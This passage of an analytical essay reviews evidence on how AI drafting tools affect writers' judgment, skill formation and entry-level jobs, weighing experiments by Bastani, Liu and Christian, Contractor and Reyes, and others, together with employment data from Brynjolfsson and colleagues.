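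The other reason is that a generated draft makes it easy to stop, because the writer can deliver it unchanged without the thinking a blank page requires. Suppose a better version would take 4 units of effort now and bring 5 units of benefit later. A patient writer would do the work, but a writer who counts later benefits at 70% of their value would count the benefit as only 3.5 units and stop, perhaps knowing that the draft isn't quite what they meant.

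Fourie says neither part of this prediction has been tested on scholars. The closest evidence he cites is an experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, who gave 2,582 people a writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side of a public issue. Participants' opinions ended up about 0.4 points closer to the assistant's side on a five-point scale, and warning them made no measurable difference. The experiment shows that suggestions can change what writers believe, but it does not show that writers rank good arguments below familiar ones.

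*Reactive Writers* (2026) describes AI autocomplete as influencing what people think and write about, as well as how they write. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), people followed the AI's suggestion more closely in an analytical task than in a creative one. But the AI gave a direct answer in the analytical task and looser guidance in the creative one, so the difference may have little to do with the kind of writing.

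### Whether drafting can be separated from thinking

The economist Deirdre McCloskey argued in 1985 that content and expression can't be separated, because authors discover the details of an argument by writing it out, and often find that its foundations are faulty. If she is right, a model that takes over the drafting also takes over part of the thinking, so it makes little sense to assume that it can save authors work without affecting their judgment.

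Fourie accepts the first half of this, which is why his model includes a second product, but he concedes that he can't fully answer the rest. His case for drafting with AI is strongest where composing and judging hardly affect each other, as in describing a standard method, and weakest for an original argument from unsettled evidence. A product page is closer to the standard method, and an investigative feature is closer to the original argument. Fourie discloses that he used Claude and OpenAI's Codex for drafting and revising the paper, among other things, so he isn't hostile to the technology.

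Daniel Kodsi, the editor of the *Philosophers' Magazine*, sees less of a break with the past, arguing that writers have always relied on teachers, editors, dictionaries and style guides. He is quoted in Inframethodology's *Why Scholars and Students Should Write Their Own Sentences and Paragraphs* (2026), a blog post that takes the opposite view. His comparison works well for correcting sentences, but a dictionary can't write the first account of a problem. Ghostwriters have always been able to do that, as Fourie points out, though few people could afford one for everything they wrote.

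Faster drafting also helps authors by letting them test more versions of an argument. An author with B hours who spends *c* hours drafting each version and *s* hours checking it can examine B/(*c* + *s*) versions. In Fourie's example, an author has 40 hours, and each version takes seven hours to draft and one to check, so the author can examine five. If a model cuts drafting to one hour, the author can examine 20. Even if drafting took no time, the limit would be 40, because somebody still has to check each version. Versions from the same model also tend to be alike, so the best of 20 may be only slightly better than the best of five.

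Researchers writing in a second language should gain the most from LLMs, since drafting is hardest for them. Kusumegi and colleagues estimated that researchers' monthly output of preprints rose by 36% to 60%, depending on the archive, after they began to show signs of using LLMs. On two of the archives, the rise was about 89% for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions. For those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, it was between 24% and 46%.

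These figures fit the prediction but probably overstate the gains. The researchers dated each person's adoption from the first month with a flagged paper, and a month with many papers is more likely to contain one. Publishing more papers also doesn't show that a writer is choosing better arguments.

### What people can do once the model is gone

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave about a thousand secondary-school students mathematics problems to practise. Students with ordinary access to GPT-4 did 48% better than the control group during practice, but 17% worse in a later exam without it. Students who used a version that gave hints instead of answers did 127% better in practice and had no clear disadvantage in the exam.

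*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews this experiment and others like it, including work by Yizhou Fan and colleagues on essays, Barcaui on university coursework, and Shen and Tamkin on programming. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three more experiments, in which people solved problems with GPT-5 for a few minutes before the researchers removed it without warning.

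| Experiment | People and task | While using AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | About 1,000 students, mathematics | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Liu, Christian and colleagues | 585 adults, fractions | Better | 71% solved, control group 77% |
| | 168 adults, reading comprehension | Better | 76% solved, control group 89% |
| Yizhou Fan and colleagues | 117 people, essays | Better essays | No clear difference in knowledge |
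| Barcaui | 120 undergraduates, coursework | – | 11 points lower after 45 days |
| Shen and Tamkin | Software engineers, unfamiliar programming library | No clear time saving | 17% lower on a quiz |

The table leaves out the first of Liu and Christian's experiments, which had the largest gap, 57% against 74%. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but anyone with AI could reach three by asking for the answers. They excluded 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only six of the 191 with AI, so the AI group kept more people who were bad at fractions. The second experiment fixed this with a test beforehand, and the gap shrank to six points.

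In that second experiment, people who mostly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints. They had chosen how to use the model, so the gap may partly reflect existing differences between the two groups. Pay in these experiments also didn't depend on people's answers, so they lost no money by giving up, whereas a freelancer who abandons an article doesn't get paid.

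Two experiments on writing had more encouraging results. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had 211 undergraduates spend up to 35 minutes learning about a technical topic and writing an essay on it, with or without AI. On a test taken a week later without AI, the students who had been allowed to use AI scored 3.9 percentage points higher than the control group, which averaged 50%.

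The exception was students who had AI do the work for them. Their first essays were 1.5 standard deviations better than the control group's, but a week later this advantage had vanished. Fourie predicts this pattern, but the evidence comes from very few students. About 70% of students with access used AI, and 9% of those users fell into this group. If half of the 211 students had access, that is about seven people.

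In *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave 2,238 people a short lesson on professional writing, then had them practise rewriting a poor cover letter. Those who practised with an AI tool typed about a quarter as much as those who practised alone, but the letters they wrote the next day without the tool were 0.41 standard deviations better. In another experiment, practice with AI improved later letters slightly more than personal feedback from professional editors, who had 25 years' experience on average. Reading one letter that the AI had revised worked as well as practising with the AI.

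This is good evidence that a model can teach by example, but the scoring favoured the tool. The researchers graded letters on the same five principles, such as brevity and easy navigation, that the tool followed when revising letters. When separate judges chose which applicant they would rather interview, applicants taught by AI and those taught by editors did equally well. The participants were also improving an existing letter, so they didn't have to work out what to say, the step Fourie thinks is risky to delegate.

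### How far this applies to professionals

Most of these people were students or were doing short exercises. An experienced writer already has the judgment that such exercises are meant to build. Fan points out that a person can be an expert in one field and a learner in another. The software engineers who did badly on the quiz were professionals learning something new. A copywriter with 20 years' experience who moves into medical writing is in a similar position.

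The closest evidence on professional writing comes from a trial with patent lawyers. According to its registration, Autor's *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, the lawyers received training and a specialised AI tool for drafting and criticising patent claims, the sentences that define what an invention covers. Some of the researchers work for Google. The newsletter The Signal reports that the trial included 133 lawyers at 11 American firms and lasted three months. Lawyers who had used the tool then outperformed the control group by 0.32 standard deviations when working without it.

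The senior lawyers gained 0.45 standard deviations, while the juniors had more good results and more poor ones. Contractor and Reyes also report that unaided work improved among senior lawyers but not among junior ones. Experienced professionals may therefore learn from a model, at least over a few months, but beginners can't count on doing so.

An experiment with law students complicates Fourie's advice to write one's own account before using a model. Students who used AI early did better later, even without it, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, an interview with Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers. Revising with AI was riskier. Midwest Frontier AI reports that AI improved the weakest work but could make the strongest worse. The best order may therefore depend on the task and on how much the writer already knows. Fourie himself notes that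 true beginners often learn more from a worked example than from struggling alone.

None of these experiments followed writers for years, which is how long it takes to become a good editor or reporter.

### Fewer first jobs

Cline (2026), in *Who learns to think like a lawyer*, describes how a junior lawyer drafts a memorandum, a senior lawyer marks it up, and the junior revises it. Writers have trained in a similar way. Trainee reporters wrote news briefs, junior copywriters wrote product pages, and editorial assistants proofread. This work gave them three of the four kinds of practice in Fourie's equation, with an editor supplying the feedback.

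Employers could afford to train people this way because they needed the text anyway. Suppose a trainee earning $25 an hour takes six hours to write a page that a freelancer would supply for $120. The trainee costs the employer $30 more. If a model and a quick edit can supply the page for $15, the extra cost rises to $135. The employer may also lose this investment if the trainee leaves for a better job.

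Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) warns that today's gains from AI come mainly from experts who developed their judgment before AI existed, and that these gains may not last once those experts retire. Its claim that firms are hiring fewer juniors because of AI needs employment data to support it.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, provide the most detailed figures, using American payroll records for several million full-time employees. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace:

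0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81

Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employers hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more of them, and base pay hardly changed. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly have AI do tasks for them rather than use it for help while doing the tasks themselves.

The researchers don't claim that AI caused the whole gap, and several of their own results suggest caution:

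- **Education.** The most exposed occupations did about 18 percentage points worse than the least exposed. Accounting for how many workers in each occupation have degrees cuts this to 9 points. Some of the decline may therefore be a problem for graduates in general, though AI may also be best at the kind of knowledge that degrees teach.
- **The pandemic.** Exposed occupations had boomed for young workers by mid-2020. Their relative position has since fallen by about 30 points, of which roughly 13 merely undid the boom.
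- **Other data.** Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13.2 points in the payroll records but only 2.2 in a large government survey, where it could easily be chance.

Lambert and Schindler studied online professional profiles and job advertisements and found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link with AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues didn't find this in the payroll records they studied.

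The 19% also combines many occupations, including software development and customer service, so it isn't an estimate for junior writers. The records over-represent large firms and leave out freelancers. The figure makes a decline in entry-level writing jobs plausible, but it doesn't measure the size of any such decline.

The evidence is more direct for beginners who freelance. In Teutloff and colleagues' data, job posts fell most for work such as "About Us" pages and property descriptions, which a client could risk giving to someone without a record. Newcomers can still write such pages for practice, but clients pay them for it and correct their work less often.

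Some first jobs survive but teach different skills. Reporters at Cleveland.com who send their notes to the rewrite desk get plenty of practice gathering and checking facts, but little practice writing stories. If McCloskey is right, they also miss the stage when a reporter notices a hole in the story while there is still time to phone someone.
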